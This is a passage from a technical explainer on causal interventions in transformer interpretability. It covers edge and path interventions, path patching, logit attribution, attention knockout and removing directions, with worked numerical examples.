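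The rule of Janzing and colleagues is even stricter because it requires an independent draw for every arrow, not just for every component. Suppose the researcher cuts both arrows out of A, and the donors are x = 0 and x = 4, for which A is 0 and 12. If B receives 0 and Y receives 12, then B = −1 and Y = 2 + 12 − 1 = 13. No single value of A gives that pair. An info intervention, which sends one value to all of A's children, is a special case of an operation that can send each child a different value.

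### Edge interventions

Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2014), in *Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions*, call that operation an edge intervention. It assigns values to chosen arrows in a causal graph. If the arrow from A to B is assigned a value, B receives that value in place of A's. Each variable is then computed from its own equation, using the assigned values for parents along the chosen arrows and, for its other parents, the values they take under the same intervention. This procedure always ends because the graph has no cycles.

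The small network has two arrows out of A, and sending either 6 or 0 along each of them gives four cases:

| B receives | Y receives | B | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | −4 | 4 |
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 0 | 6 | −1 | 7 |
| 6 | 0 | −4 | −2 |

These four numbers let us separate the direct effect of A from the effect that runs through B. Changing A from 6 to 0 for Y alone, with B held at −4, moves Y from 4 to −2, a direct effect of −6. Letting B respond then moves Y from −2 to 1, an indirect effect of +3. The two add up to the total effect of −3. In transformers, researchers use edge interventions to remove a component's contribution from one reader at a time. The best-known method is path patching.

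The idea predates its use in networks and also applies to models without sums. Suppose someone in the medical example falsifies the charts so that doctors believe every case is mild, but the patients' actual severity doesn't change. This sets the value passed along the arrow Z → T to "mild" and leaves Z → Y unchanged. Doctors now treat 20% of all patients. Severe cases recover at a rate of 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.34 and mild cases still recover at 0.74, so the overall rate is 0.54. It was 0.60 with accurate charts, and it would be 0.74 under do(Z = mild), which makes every case actually mild.

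An edge intervention reduces to an ordinary intervention on a variable when all of the variable's arrows that lead to the outcome of interest carry the same assigned value. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen call the ordinary intervention a node intervention, and the condition is called node consistency. In the second row of the table, both arrows carry 0, so the outcome is the one under do(A = 0). In the last two rows, the researcher has replaced the value on only one arrow, so the edge intervention does not reduce to a node intervention. The same would be true if she assigned 0 to one arrow and 12 to the other.

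Node consistency depends on which outcome the researcher measures. If she measures only B, the arrow from A to Y is irrelevant, since nothing flows from Y back to B. Feeding 0 to B alone is then equivalent to do(A = 0), and both give B = −1. They differ only when she measures Y. In a transformer, cutting a component's output to a single reader therefore affects that reader's output just as an ordinary intervention on the component would, but it usually affects the logits differently.

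With observational data, node consistency decides whether an effect can be calculated. For example, if a drug has a side effect M, its direct effect on survival depends on Y(a′, M(a)), the patient's survival if she took drug a′ but had the side effect that drug a would have given her. Nobody can observe this, because a patient who takes a′ doesn't take a. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen prove that under the weaker of two standard causal models, the data determine the result of an edge intervention only if it is node consistent. An idealised trial could test that model's assumptions. Under the stronger model, the data determine the result of every edge intervention, but the model assumes that outcomes under conflicting treatments are independent, which no trial can check in general.

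They accept that one may be able to construct such conflicting outcomes for some kinds of unit, such as the logic gates of a digital circuit. A neural network is a unit of this kind. The researcher can run the same prompt with A = 6, store B, run it again with A = 0, and put the stored B into the second run. This gives the −2 in the last row of the table without any assumptions about independence.

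The same freedom extends to what Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen call path interventions, which change a variable only along one route through the graph. If we set x = 0 only along the route x → A → B → Y, B must receive the value A would have at x = 0, which is 0, while Y still receives the ordinary A, which is 6. In a population, this requires the value of A under two conflicting conditions at once, and the data don't determine the answer even under the stronger model. In the network, we can evaluate A = 3x twice, once for each value of x, and Y is 7.

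### Expanded graphs

In *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2021) aim to study direct effects without quantities such as Y(a′, M(a)), which do not correspond to any experiment on A and M. They expand the graph by supposing that the treatment has separable components, each contributing to its overall effect, and they intervene on those components. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen give the example that if smoking harms the heart only through nicotine, then nicotine-free cigarettes affect the heart as not smoking would, but keep smoking's other effects.

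Robins and colleagues consider a hypothetical pair of studies of ivermectin, a drug for river blindness. In a randomised trial (A = 1), patients are randomly assigned to take the drug or not, and they have access to a clinic that treats a dangerous side effect. Outside the trial (A = 0), patients decide for themselves whether to take the drug, and they have no clinic. Then Y(1, M(0)) is the eyesight of a patient who has the clinic but makes the same choice about the drug as she would have made outside the trial. Being in the trial therefore combines two things, the way patients come to get the drug and the presence of a clinic. An experimenter could separate them by opening a clinic for people who choose their own treatment and telling them about it only after they have chosen.

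The example also shows how the usual formula for direct effects, which relies on the stronger causal model, can fail. Some patients are more willing than others to accept medical care, and this affects both who takes ivermectin outside the trial and who accepts the clinic's treatment inside it. The formula's independence assumption is therefore false, even though the weaker model holds.

For the small network, the expansion adds one copy of A for each reader:

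- A = 3x
- A₁ = A, the copy that B receives
- A₂ = A, the copy that Y receives
- B = −0.5(x + A₁)
- Y = x + A₂ + B

Cutting A off from only B is now do(A₁ = 0), a hard intervention on a variable in the graph. It leaves A and A₂ at 6 and gives B = −1 and Y = 7. Setting both copies to 0 is the info intervention σ(A = 0), which gives Y = 1 and leaves A at 6. Gong and Zhu use the same construction for any graph by adding a node on every arrow.

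No do-intervention on A can produce Y = 7, but a do-intervention on the expanded graph can. This partly reconciles the two views of removal, but the expanded graph needs a justification. In medicine, the separate components have to exist, and Robins and colleagues see it as a merit of their approach that a future trial could test the claims it leads to. In a network, the copies are easy to make, since a researcher can always give one reader a different number from the others.

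They are less natural in the layered graph, where B receives A only as part of the stream r1 = x + A. To remove A from B's input there, the researcher has to send r1 − A along the arrow from r1 to B. This value equals x, so it changes with the prompt and no single constant describes the edit. In the expanded graph, the same edit sends 0 on every prompt.

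## Removing a contribution from one reader: path patching, logit attribution and attention knockout

The expanded graph, with separate copies A₁ and A₂, describes an experiment that researchers can run on any transformer. Every later component takes the residual stream as input, and so does the final conversion to logits. A short piece of code can alter that input for one reader while the others receive the ordinary stream.

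### Editing the input of one reader

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso write the edit as a formula. To change what reader j receives from component i, they compute:

patched input of j = input of j − output of i + replacement output of i

Path patching replaces component i's contribution to one reader's input with the output that component i had on another prompt. To simply remove the contribution, the researcher replaces it with zero. In both cases the researcher edits a copy of the residual stream, as with any edit to one layer's input.

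In the small network, removing A from B's ordinary input of 8 gives 8 − 6 + 0 = 2, and removing it from the final sum gives 4 − 6 + 0 = −2. These are the edge interventions that sent 0 to only one of A's children, and they again give Y = 7 and Y = −2, respectively.

The subtracted output has to come from the current run. If the researcher also feeds A the value 0 instead of x, A outputs 0 and the stream at B is 2. Subtracting A's current output correctly leaves 2. Subtracting 6, its output in the ordinary run, would give −4, because the stream no longer contains that 6.

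Testing arrows individually is slow. Automated Circuit Discovery, a search procedure, needs a separate run for each arrow, and GPT-2's unrolled graph has more than 32,000 of them. Edge attribution patching estimates every arrow's effect at once. It multiplies the change in a reader's input by the gradient, the rate at which the measured output responds to small changes in that input. For the arrow from A to B, the input changes by −6 and Y changes by −0.5 per unit, so the estimate is +3. This estimate is exact because B is linear, unlike real components. For nonlinear components, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso describe a refinement that applies the patches at several partial strengths and averages the estimates.

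### Total effect and direct effect

The total effect, which an ablation measures, lets everything after the component respond. The direct effect lets nothing else respond. McGrath and colleagues define it, for a variable Z that changes from its ordinary value to z′, as:

direct effect = Y under do(Z = z′, M = m) − ordinary Y

M stands for all the variables other than Z and Y, and m for the values they have in the ordinary run. The definition therefore involves intervening on many variables at once, although only Z is set to a new value.

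For zeroing A, the edge interventions gave a direct effect of −6 (Y = −2), an indirect effect of +3 (Y = 7) and a total effect of −3 (Y = 1). The direct and indirect effects add up to the total only because Y is a plain sum. If the network's output were Y² instead, it would be 16 in the ordinary run, 4 with A removed for the output alone, 49 with A removed for B alone, and 1 with A removed for both. The direct and indirect effects would then be −12 and +33, which add up to 21, while the total effect would be −15. Probabilities are also nonlinear functions of the logits, so subtracting the direct effect on a probability from the total effect generally does not give the indirect effect.

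A researcher who only zeroed A would see a drop of 3 but could not tell that it came from two effects in opposite directions.

### Path patching

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to measure such effects in GPT-2 small, the 12-layer version of GPT-2. They studied sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The method uses two prompts, the original and a donor prompt with the same structure but three unrelated names. To test the influence of one attention head on one reader, a researcher takes these steps:

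1. Run the network on both prompts and save all the activations.
2. Run the original prompt again, giving the chosen head its output from the donor prompt and holding every other head at its original output.
3. Save the input that reaches the reader in this run.
4. Run the original prompt once more with the saved input in place of the reader's ordinary input, and let everything after the reader respond.

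In the small network, with x = 0 as the donor prompt, A's donor output is 0. If B is the reader, the saved input is 2 + 0 = 2, and the last run gives Y = 7.

Wang and colleagues hold the other heads fixed but recompute the MLP layers and the normalisations, so their direct effect includes any influence that passes through MLP layers. McGrath and colleagues' definition excludes it. If B were an attention head, both definitions would give −6 for the direct effect of A on Y. If B were an MLP layer, Wang and colleagues' procedure would recompute it and give −3. Two papers can report different direct effects for the same component without either being wrong, so readers have to check what each one held fixed.

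Wang and colleagues used path patching to find which attention heads in GPT-2 affect particular readers. They measured how far the logit of the correct name exceeded that of the repeated name, which was 3.56 on average. With the logits as the reader, only a few late heads had a large effect. Patching three of them lowered the difference, and patching two others raised it. The first three copy a name from earlier in the sentence into the output. A head computes a query at the position where it writes and a key at each position it can draw on. Comparing the query with the keys determines how much weight each position gets, and the value is what the head carries over. When Wang and colleagues made the queries of the three copying heads the reader, they found four earlier heads that affected the result. These heads reduce the weight that the copying heads give to the repeated name, which is why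 the model answers "Mary" instead of "John".

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues generalised the method from single arrows to whole paths from the input to the output. They write out the network's equation in full and give each occurrence of the input its own label. For the small network:

Y = x₀ + 3x₁ − 0.5(x₂ + 3x₃)

Each label belongs to one path. For instance, x₃ is the input to the path through A and then B. The corresponding graph is a tree, with a separate copy of each component for each of its readers. The researcher divides the paths into important and unimportant ones, feeds the original prompt to the important paths and the donor prompt to the rest, and compares the output with the ordinary run. If the division is right, the output should hardly change. Setting x₃ to 0 gives 7 and setting x₁ to 0 gives −2, as before.

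Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested each input to induction heads separately. On the simplest account, an induction head's value and query depend only on the token at their own position, and its key depends only on one earlier head, which records what the previous token was. They tested each of these claims by feeding unrelated text to all the other paths into that input. They scored each claim from 0% (as much damage as feeding unrelated text to the induction heads entirely) to 100% (no change in the loss on any token). The value claim scored 64.1%, the query claim 48.7% and the key claim 53.3%. The three claims together scored 28.2%.

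Part of the failure came from first-layer heads that attend to their own position and so pass on much the same information as the token. Restoring those paths raised the value score to 86.2% and the query score to 72.6%, but the key score barely moved. The key also used tokens further back, and one of the induction heads repeated earlier words outside any repeated sequence. With paths for these effects included, the score reached 73.5%. Ablating a first-layer head would have affected the induction head's query, key and value at once, so the change in loss would not have shown which of them depended on that head.

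Researchers disagree about how to treat paths that cancel. Suppose a network computes Y = x + f(x), with f(x) = −x, so that Y is always 0. If the prompt is x = 2 and the donor is x = 5, patching the direct path gives 5 − 2 = 3, and patching the path through f gives 2 − 5 = −3. Patching both with the same donor gives 5 − 5 = 0, the ordinary output. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues regard this as the right result. Although each path is important on its own, the two together are unimportant, at least on the texts tested, and an explanation of the network can leave both out. This violates the rule of Janzing and colleagues that if a set of arrows has zero strength, so does every subset of it.

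Both positions are defensible. Dropping the pair is reasonable for someone who wants the shortest accurate account of the network's behaviour, but someone who plans to edit f needs to know that the two paths carry information, because changing only one breaks the cancellation.

*The Same But Different* (2024), a comparison of how models process different languages, describes path patching as the most standard technique in mechanistic interpretability. It says path patching's main advantage is its wide adoption, which makes results easier to compare with earlier work. It also notes that path patching alone only identifies which heads matter. Wang and colleagues needed other evidence, such as where their heads attended, to work out what the heads did.

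### Which graphs contain the arrow from A to Y

Calling the removal of A for Y alone an edit of one arrow assumes that the arrow exists. It does in the unrolled graph but not in the layered graph, where A's only child is r1. The same edit takes a different form in each graph:

| Graph | The edit that removes A for Y alone | Same value on every prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Layered | Y receives r1 − A in place of r1 | No |
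| Unrolled | the arrow from A to Y carries 0 | Yes |
| Unrolled, with one copy of A per reader | do(A₂ = 0) | Yes |
| Tree | x₁ = 0 | Yes |

In the layered graph, A is not a parent of Y, but the edit also needs A's value. In the tree, the edit is a hard intervention on one copy of the input. This intervention matches the other rows only because A is 0 when x is 0. If A were 3x + 1, setting x₁ to 0 would leave 1 in the sum.

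In *Regression Identifiability and Edge Interventions in Linear Structural Equation Models*, Yao and Evans (2022) treat an edge intervention as removing an arrow or changing its strength. Removing the arrow from A to Y changes only A's coefficient in the equation for Y, from 1 to 0.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that the available paths depend on how the graph is written, and they deliberately rewrite it to permit finer claims. They can split an attention layer into heads. They can also split an activation into its projection onto some directions plus a remainder, or into its average value plus the deviation from that average. All these graphs compute the same function on every input.

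So a researcher can almost always draw a graph in which her edit is an intervention on an arrow, and describing the edit that way is therefore not very informative. But the graph must still match the network's computation exactly. The unrolled graph does because the network adds its components' outputs together, and it would not if the network multiplied them.

### Reading direct effects from an ordinary run

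The same additivity lets us find direct effects on the logits without editing anything. Direct logit attribution passes a component's output alone through the final conversion and reads off its contribution to a token's logit. McGrath and colleagues show how this relates to removal.

Write the final stream as a sum of terms c₁, c₂ and so on, one for each component and one for the encoded token. Let σ be the root mean square of the whole stream, and let w be the fixed list of numbers that converts the scaled stream into the logit of one token. Multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results, written with a dot, gives:

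logit = (c₁ · w + c₂ · w + …) / σ

Now replace c₁ with another value c₁′ and hold σ and all the other terms at their ordinary values. The other terms cancel in the subtraction:

new logit − old logit = (c₁′ · w − c₁ · w) / σ

If c₁′ is zero, the change is −(c₁ · w) / σ. Direct logit attribution is (c₁ · w) / σ, so the direct effect of zeroing a component is its attribution with the sign reversed. McGrath and colleagues write that the two are equal in this case, but the last line of their derivation contains the minus sign. In the small network, which has no normalisation, A's attribution is 6 and the direct effect of zeroing it is −6.

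When an ablation replaces an output with one from a donor prompt instead of with zero, the direct effect also includes the attribution of the donor's output. McGrath and colleagues expect this attribution to be negligible for well-chosen donors. When they used 15 donor prompts for each ablation, the ablated layer's attribution was close to zero on average but varied widely between donors.

One ordinary run gives the attribution of every component, and the attributions add up to the logit. In the small network they are 2, 6 and −4, which sum to 4. The researcher can tell from this run how removing any of these contributions would change the logit, because they know that the last equation is a sum. Observing a system isn't normally enough to predict the effect of an intervention.

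Logit attribution leaves out how later components would respond to the removal, and McGrath and colleagues found that it agreed poorly with total effects in most layers of their model. It also gives zero for every output at an earlier token position, because such an output can affect the next token only through an attention head that carries it to the last position.

In practice, the scaling is often approximate too. Wang and colleagues checked their name-copying heads by comparing each head's attention weight on a name with how strongly its output pointed towards that name's logit, and found a correlation above 0.81 over 500 samples. They left normalisation out of the calculation and report that more complicated approximations gave similar results.

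### Holding the normalisation fixed

Removing a component also changes the divisor, as in the earlier example with the stream (6, 8), and logit attribution doesn't account for this. Suppose one component writes (3, 0) and the rest of the network writes (0, 4), so the final stream is (3, 4), and each entry is one token's logit after scaling. For simplicity, let the divisor be the stream's Euclidean length, which is 5. McGrath and colleagues use the root mean square, which differs from the length only by a constant factor, here √2, so it would give the same comparison.

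| | First logit | Second logit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | 3/5 = 0.6 | 4/5 = 0.8 |
| Component removed, divisor kept at 5 | 0 | 4/5 = 0.8 |
| Component removed, divisor recomputed | 0 | 4/4 = 1 |

The component wrote nothing to the second entry, so direct logit attribution correctly gives it a contribution of 0 there. But removing it raises the second logit by 0.2 if the network recomputes the divisor, because its only effect on that logit is through the divisor.

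Keeping the divisor at 5 is a second edit on top of the removal, and whether it belongs to the direct effect again depends on the graph. If the divisor is a separate variable, the definition of a direct effect requires holding it at its ordinary value, and direct logit attribution is exact. If normalisation is part of the reader, as in the circuit graphs that Tan and colleagues described in 2026, the divisor must change with the removal, and the direct effect on the second logit is 0.2. Path patching as Wang and colleagues implement it recomputes the normalisation, so it measures this second version of the direct effect.

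The difference is usually small for a single component in a large model. If a component's output is at right angles to the rest of the stream and a tenth as long as the whole, removing it shortens the stream by only about 0.5%. In the example, the component's output was 60% as long as the whole, and the remaining logit rose by a quarter. Removing a component can also lengthen the stream and lower the remaining logits. For example, removing a component that wrote (0, −4) changes the stream from (3, 4) to (3, 8), and the first logit falls from 0.6 to 0.35.

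### Attention knockout

Only attention heads move information between positions, so cutting the connection between two positions is another way to remove a contribution from one reader. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) call their version attention knockout. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, they used it to study how GPT-2 and GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, recall facts, such as when completing "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple".

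At each position, a head scores every position it can draw on. The softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to 1 by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The head outputs the weighted sum of the value vectors. To block one position from drawing on another, Geva and colleagues set the score for that pair to minus infinity before the softmax, in every head of the layer. The weight for that pair becomes exactly 0, and the remaining weights still add up to 1.

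Suppose that, at "by", a head gives weights of 0.5 to "Beats", 0.3 to "Music" and 0.2 to "owned". Two ways of removing "Beats" give different results:

| | "Beats" | "Music" | "owned" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Attention knockout | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| "Beats" term set to zero | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

If the values are single numbers, say 10 for "Beats", 2 for "Music" and 6 for "owned", the ordinary output is 6.8. Knockout gives 3.6 and zeroing the term gives 1.8. In general, knockout multiplies the other terms by 1 / (1 − the blocked weight), which is 2 here.

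The head's output is a sum, like the residual stream, so zeroing the term edits one arrow and leaves the other two terms unchanged. Knockout instead replaces a score with a constant. In a graph where scores, weights and values are separate variables, this is a hard intervention on the score, and it affects all three weights through the softmax.

But zeroing the term does not remove everything that "Beats" contributes, because its score also affects the other two weights. The exponentials of the three scores were in the ratio 5 : 3 : 2, so the other two weights were 0.3 and 0.2. If a different word in place of "Beats" had produced 15 instead of 5, they would have been 0.15 and 0.1. Zeroing the term leaves these two weights as they were, so the output still depends on which word was there. Knockout changes them to 0.6 and 0.4 in both cases. In a coarser graph, with a single arrow from each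 position to the head, knockout is therefore the operation that cuts the arrow completely.

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) uses the other operation, which it calls Value Zeroing. It sets one token's value vector to zero in every head of a layer, leaves the attention weights unchanged, and measures how much another token's representation changes by the end of the layer. The paper argues against removing a token's whole representation from the input because this changes the attention weights, so the altered run no longer has the attention pattern being studied.

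The paper tests Value Zeroing on BERT, an earlier language model that fills in missing words, using sentences where one word determines the right answer. In "The pictures of Martha [blank] not disgust Anne", for example, "pictures" makes the answer "do" instead of "does". Value Zeroing picked out the decisive words better than the other methods tested, while raw attention weights did worse than random scores.

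Geva and colleagues write that Value Zeroing has the same blocking effect as knockout. Both methods keep the blocked value vector from reaching the reader, but they affect the head's output differently.

The results depend on some choices in the procedure. Geva and colleagues stopped the last position from attending to chosen positions over a window of layers, nine in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Their GPT-2 has 48 layers with 25 heads each, so blocking one position changes 225 heads. Blocking the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle to upper layers lowered the probability of the predicted answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, and the effect was largest in earlier layers. They conclude that the last position first takes in the relation, here ownership, and then the subject.

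Part of the 60% drop has another cause. Blocking the first position of a prompt damages the prediction whatever word is there, and the subject is often at the start. When Geva and colleagues left the first position unblocked, the largest drop from blocking the subject was 40%. They attribute the first-position effect to a bias towards that position in such models. Renormalisation may also contribute, though they didn't test this. If a head gave 0.9 of its weight to the first position, blocking it would multiply the head's other terms by 10, and the damage could come from the enlarged terms rather than the missing one. Running Value Zeroing on the same prompts would help separate the two explanations.

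Blocking an arrow between two positions also leaves indirect routes open. Information about "Beats" could pass to "owned" in an early layer and from there to "by". Geva and colleagues acknowledge that information may already have crossed in earlier layers, so they block several layers at once. Blocking more layers closes more of the direct route but still leaves detours through a third position. Their claim is therefore about where critical information passes directly to the last position.

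Geva and colleagues combined knockout with a form of logit attribution. They converted each attention layer's output at the last position into token scores and checked whether the top token matched the model's final answer. In GPT-2, the two matched in at least one layer for 68.2% of prompts. When they blocked attention to the subject, the share fell to 30.2%, which suggests that attention layers often retrieve the answer itself and not just general information about the subject.

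"Knockout" can also mean removing a component's output for every reader. The same paper's "sublayer knockout" sets the outputs of ten consecutive MLP or attention layers to zero at the subject's last token. Cancelling early MLP layers in GPT-2 reduced the share of subject-related words among the representation's top tokens by about 88%, compared with less than 30% for attention layers. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) also uses a knockout that blocks a module's whole output, in models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families. It finds that early attention layers in the Qwen-based models contribute more to factual recall at the subject's last token than MLP layers do. This differs from the GPT-2 result, although the two papers don't measure quite the same outcome.

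## The view that some removals change a mechanism instead of replacing it

A component's output is a list of numbers, and a researcher may want to remove only part of what the list encodes. Interpretability studies often look for a direction that represents a property, such as whether a text is in Chinese. The direction is a fixed list of weights whose dot product with the residual stream measures how strongly the property is present. To remove the property, the researcher projects the direction out, which means subtracting the part of the stream that lies along it. The edited stream still varies with the prompt, as it does if she instead adds a fixed vector to it, as in activation steering, or edits the weights that write the direction. None of these edits replaces a component's output with a constant, so none of them seems to be a do-intervention on the component.

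### Hard, soft and interventional edits

Geiger and colleagues sort edits by what they do to a mechanism. A hard intervention replaces it with a constant, and a soft intervention replaces it with another function, which may still depend on other variables. An interventional takes the old mechanism as its input and returns a new one. The small network, where A = 3x, has room for all of them:

| Edit | New equation for A | A at x = 2 | A at x = 3 | Equation after the same edit twice |
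|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard: set A to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Soft: replace A's mechanism with −x | −x | −2 | −3 | −x |
| Interventional: halve whatever A computes | 1.5x | 3 | 4.5 | 0.75x |

Every hard intervention is also soft, because a constant is a kind of function, and every soft intervention is an interventional that ignores the mechanism it receives. In one run on a known network, halving A has the same result as replacing 3x with 1.5x. The two edits differ when someone repeats them or applies them to another network. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a variable that is true when X is above 5. Replacing its mechanism with "X is at most 5" gives the same model as negating the existing mechanism. Repeating the replacement changes nothing, but repeating the negation restores the original.

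Now let h = (3, 4) be the values of two neurons and d = (0.8, 0.6) a direction of length 1. The coordinate of h along d is z = 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.8. Projecting d out subtracts 4.8 · d = (3.84, 2.88) and leaves (−0.84, 1.12). For any input, the new values are:

- h₁′ = 0.36h₁ − 0.48h₂
- h₂′ = −0.48h₁ + 0.64h₂

After projection, each neuron's new mechanism combines the two neurons' old mechanisms. Projection is therefore an interventional on the neurons, and both neurons keep their arrows from the input.

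### Edits that act like hard interventions on new variables

Some families of interventionals still behave like hard interventions. Hard interventions on different variables give the same result in either order, and when two target the same variable, only the second takes effect. Geiger and colleagues call a family of edits with this structure an intervention algebra.

Their example is the set of edits that each fix one digit of a whole number. Fixing the tens digit of 352 to 7 gives 372, which still depends on the old value because it keeps the other two digits. Fixing the tens digit to 7 and the hundreds digit to 1 gives 172 in either order, and fixing the tens digit to 7 and then to 4 gives 342. So these edits are interventionals on the number and act as hard interventions on its digits.

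The general proof first groups edits that overwrite one another. Any list of edits can then be reduced by deleting each edit that a later one from its group overwrites and sorting the rest by group. If two lists have the same effect exactly when they reduce to the same sorted list, each group can serve as a variable and each edit in it as a value. Negation fails this condition because doing it twice is not the same as doing it once, and halving fails for the same reason.

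A second theorem covers soft interventions on single variables, which always obey both rules. The new variable's values are the replacement functions, so replacing A's mechanism with −x sets a variable called "A's mechanism" to −x. Since this works for every possible replacement, we learn very little about any particular one from it.

For directions the result has more content. Let e = (−0.6, 0.8), which is at right angles to d, and let y be the coordinate of h along e. The pair (z, y) describes the same state as the two neurons, from a rotated point of view:

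| | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons before | (3, 4) | (5, 0) |
| (z, y) before | (4.8, 1.4) | (4, −3) |
| Neurons after projecting out d | (−0.84, 1.12) | (1.8, −2.4) |
| (z, y) after | (0, 1.4) | (0, −3) |

The neurons' new values differ between the two inputs, but z is 0 for both and y keeps its old value. Projecting out d is therefore do(z = 0) in the rotated coordinates.

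Geiger and colleagues prove this for any invertible change of variables, which they call a bijective translation. Each new variable gets a mechanism that translates the new state into the old variables, runs the old mechanisms and translates the result back. A hard intervention on a new variable then corresponds to an interventional on the old ones that runs the old mechanisms, translates the result into the new variables, overwrites the chosen variable and translates back. The two descriptions agree on every solution of the model.

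The correspondence also implies that editing a single neuron can change more than one of the variables a network computes with. In one of their examples, two neurons store two binary inputs along axes tilted by 20° from the neurons' own, and the output is 1 only if both inputs are 1. When both inputs are 1, the neurons hold about 1.28 and 0.60. If a researcher sets the first neuron to 0, undoing the tilt gives about −0.20 and 0.56 instead of 1 and 1. The edit is a valid hard intervention on the neuron, but it changes both of the variables that the network uses.

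Some methods learn the rotation from data. Geiger and colleagues note that a rotation is enough only if the network represents concepts linearly. Sparse autoencoders re-express an activation as a long list of mostly inactive features. In practice they never reconstruct the activation perfectly, so deleting one of their features only approximates a hard intervention.

There may also be no single right choice of variables. *Green and grue causal variables*, which builds on a result by Peter Spirtes, extends to linear models the finding that two different sets of variables can describe one causal system equally well. It considers whether the possibility of intervening could help to choose between them. That criterion doesn't help in a neural network, because a researcher can overwrite any coordinate. Woodward's definition of a direct cause, which Eberhardt quotes, closely resembles Geiger and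 colleagues' definition of a parent. Both are relative to a set of variables. If a later component reads only the first neuron, its only direct cause in the neuron coordinates is h₁. In the rotated coordinates, h₁ = 0.8z − 0.6y, so z and y are both direct causes.

### Routes that bypass the target

That component also shows the main risk in removing a direction. The projection changes its reading from 3 to −0.84, although the researcher targeted d and not the first neuron. The first neuron's direction is not at right angles to d, so removing what lies along d also changes what the component reads.

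James Woodward, a philosopher of science, gave an account of intervention that bears on this case. Pearl defines an intervention without reference to any particular outcome, whereas Woodward defines an intervention on X with respect to an outcome Y. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* sets it out, the intervention must meet four conditions:

1. It alone determines X, whose usual causes no longer have any influence.
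2. It doesn't affect Y by a route that bypasses X.
3. Nothing that causes the intervention affects Y by such a route.
4. It leaves Y's other causes unchanged, except those on the path from X to Y.

A pill that works partly because patients expect it to work breaks the second condition if X is the drug's chemical action.

Whether projecting out d breaks it depends on what X is. If X is the coordinate z, the first neuron is an effect of X, so any change that reaches Y through that neuron has passed through X. But researchers usually want to draw conclusions about a concept. Suppose a researcher identifies d with "the text is in Chinese", and the first neuron represents "the text is a question". Projecting out d then flips the question signal from 3 to −0.84 directly, not through the network's processing of language, so a change in Y may come from either the language signal or the question signal.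 This breaks the second and fourth conditions, even though the arithmetic is the same as when X is z.

*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) similarly holds that an intervention on a treatment should change the treatment as intended without changing how the outcome depends on it. Removing a component's output leaves the network's weights unchanged, so it preserves that dependence. The difficulty is that the removal also changes things other than the treatment.

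### More than one way to set a coordinate

The researcher could try to protect the question signal by holding the first neuron at 3 and changing only the second. That also brings z to 0, and so does changing only the first:

| How z reaches 0 | Neurons | Reading along d | First neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project out d (y stays at 1.4) | (−0.84, 1.12) | 0 | −0.84 |
| Hold the first neuron at 3 | (3, −4) | 0 | 3 |
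| Hold the second neuron at 4 | (−3, 4) | 0 | −3 |

"Set z to 0" does not by itself specify an edit. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, call a manipulation ambiguous if the target's value leaves the values of the underlying causal variables open. Their example is total cholesterol, which combines LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. A medium total can mean high LDL with low HDL, where the probability of heart disease in their invented numbers is 0.8, or low LDL with high HDL, where it is 0.1. The rate in the whole population is 0.48, so a diet that brings everyone to a medium total could raise the rate to 0.8 or lower it to 0.1, depending on which combination it produces. A randomised trial of one such diet would not show that another diet with the same total would have had the opposite effect.

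They then change the numbers so that heart disease depends only on the total, and a medium total gives a 0.3 probability of heart disease however it comes about. The effect on heart disease is now definite, but the effect on another disease, which depends on HDL alone, still isn't, because its probability is 0.2 or 0.9 depending on the diet.

The same split appears in the table of neurons. A reader whose weights lie exactly along d receives 0 in all three rows, so the effect on it is determinate, but the effect on a reader of the first neuron is not. Nothing in training would make every reader line up exactly with a direction that a researcher found afterwards. A researcher who reports that she "set the language coordinate to zero" should therefore say what she held fixed.

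Projection moves h less than any other edit that sets z to 0. It moves h a distance of 4.8, while the other two edits move it 8 and 6. But this advantage depends on measuring distance in the network's own units, and a neuron's scale is partly an arbitrary result of how the network stores information.

The same problem arises when a researcher removes two directions. If she projects out d and then zeroes the first neuron, she gets (0, 1.12). In the opposite order she gets (−1.92, 2.56). Each edit alone is a hard intervention in some coordinate system, but hard interventions on two variables of the same system would commute, and these edits don't. Anyone who erases several overlapping concepts in sequence should expect the order to matter.

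### Removing a direction from the weights

A researcher can change the parameters that produce activations instead of editing the activations during a run. An attention head computes an internal vector a(x) from the prompt and adds W · a(x) to the stream, where W is its output matrix. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, analyzes the effect of projecting a unit direction u out of W on the side that receives a(x). The head's contribution loses exactly one term, the fixed vector W · u multiplied by the number u · a(x), which varies with the prompt. Projecting a direction d out of W on the side that writes to the stream likewise removes d multiplied by a number that varies with the prompt.

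The head's mechanism is now a modified copy of the old one. The effect on z depends on how many writers the researcher edits. Suppose the stream (3, 4) is the sum of a token's encoding, (1, 2), which contributes 2 to z, and a head's output, (2, 2), which contributes 2.8.

- If she projects d out of the head's weights only, the head writes (−0.24, 0.32), the stream is (0.76, 2.32), and z is 2. This is additive ablation for a single reader, the coordinate z, which loses one term from its sum and keeps the other.
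- If she also projects d out of the encoding, the stream is (−0.84, 1.12) and z is 0, just as if she had projected the stream itself.

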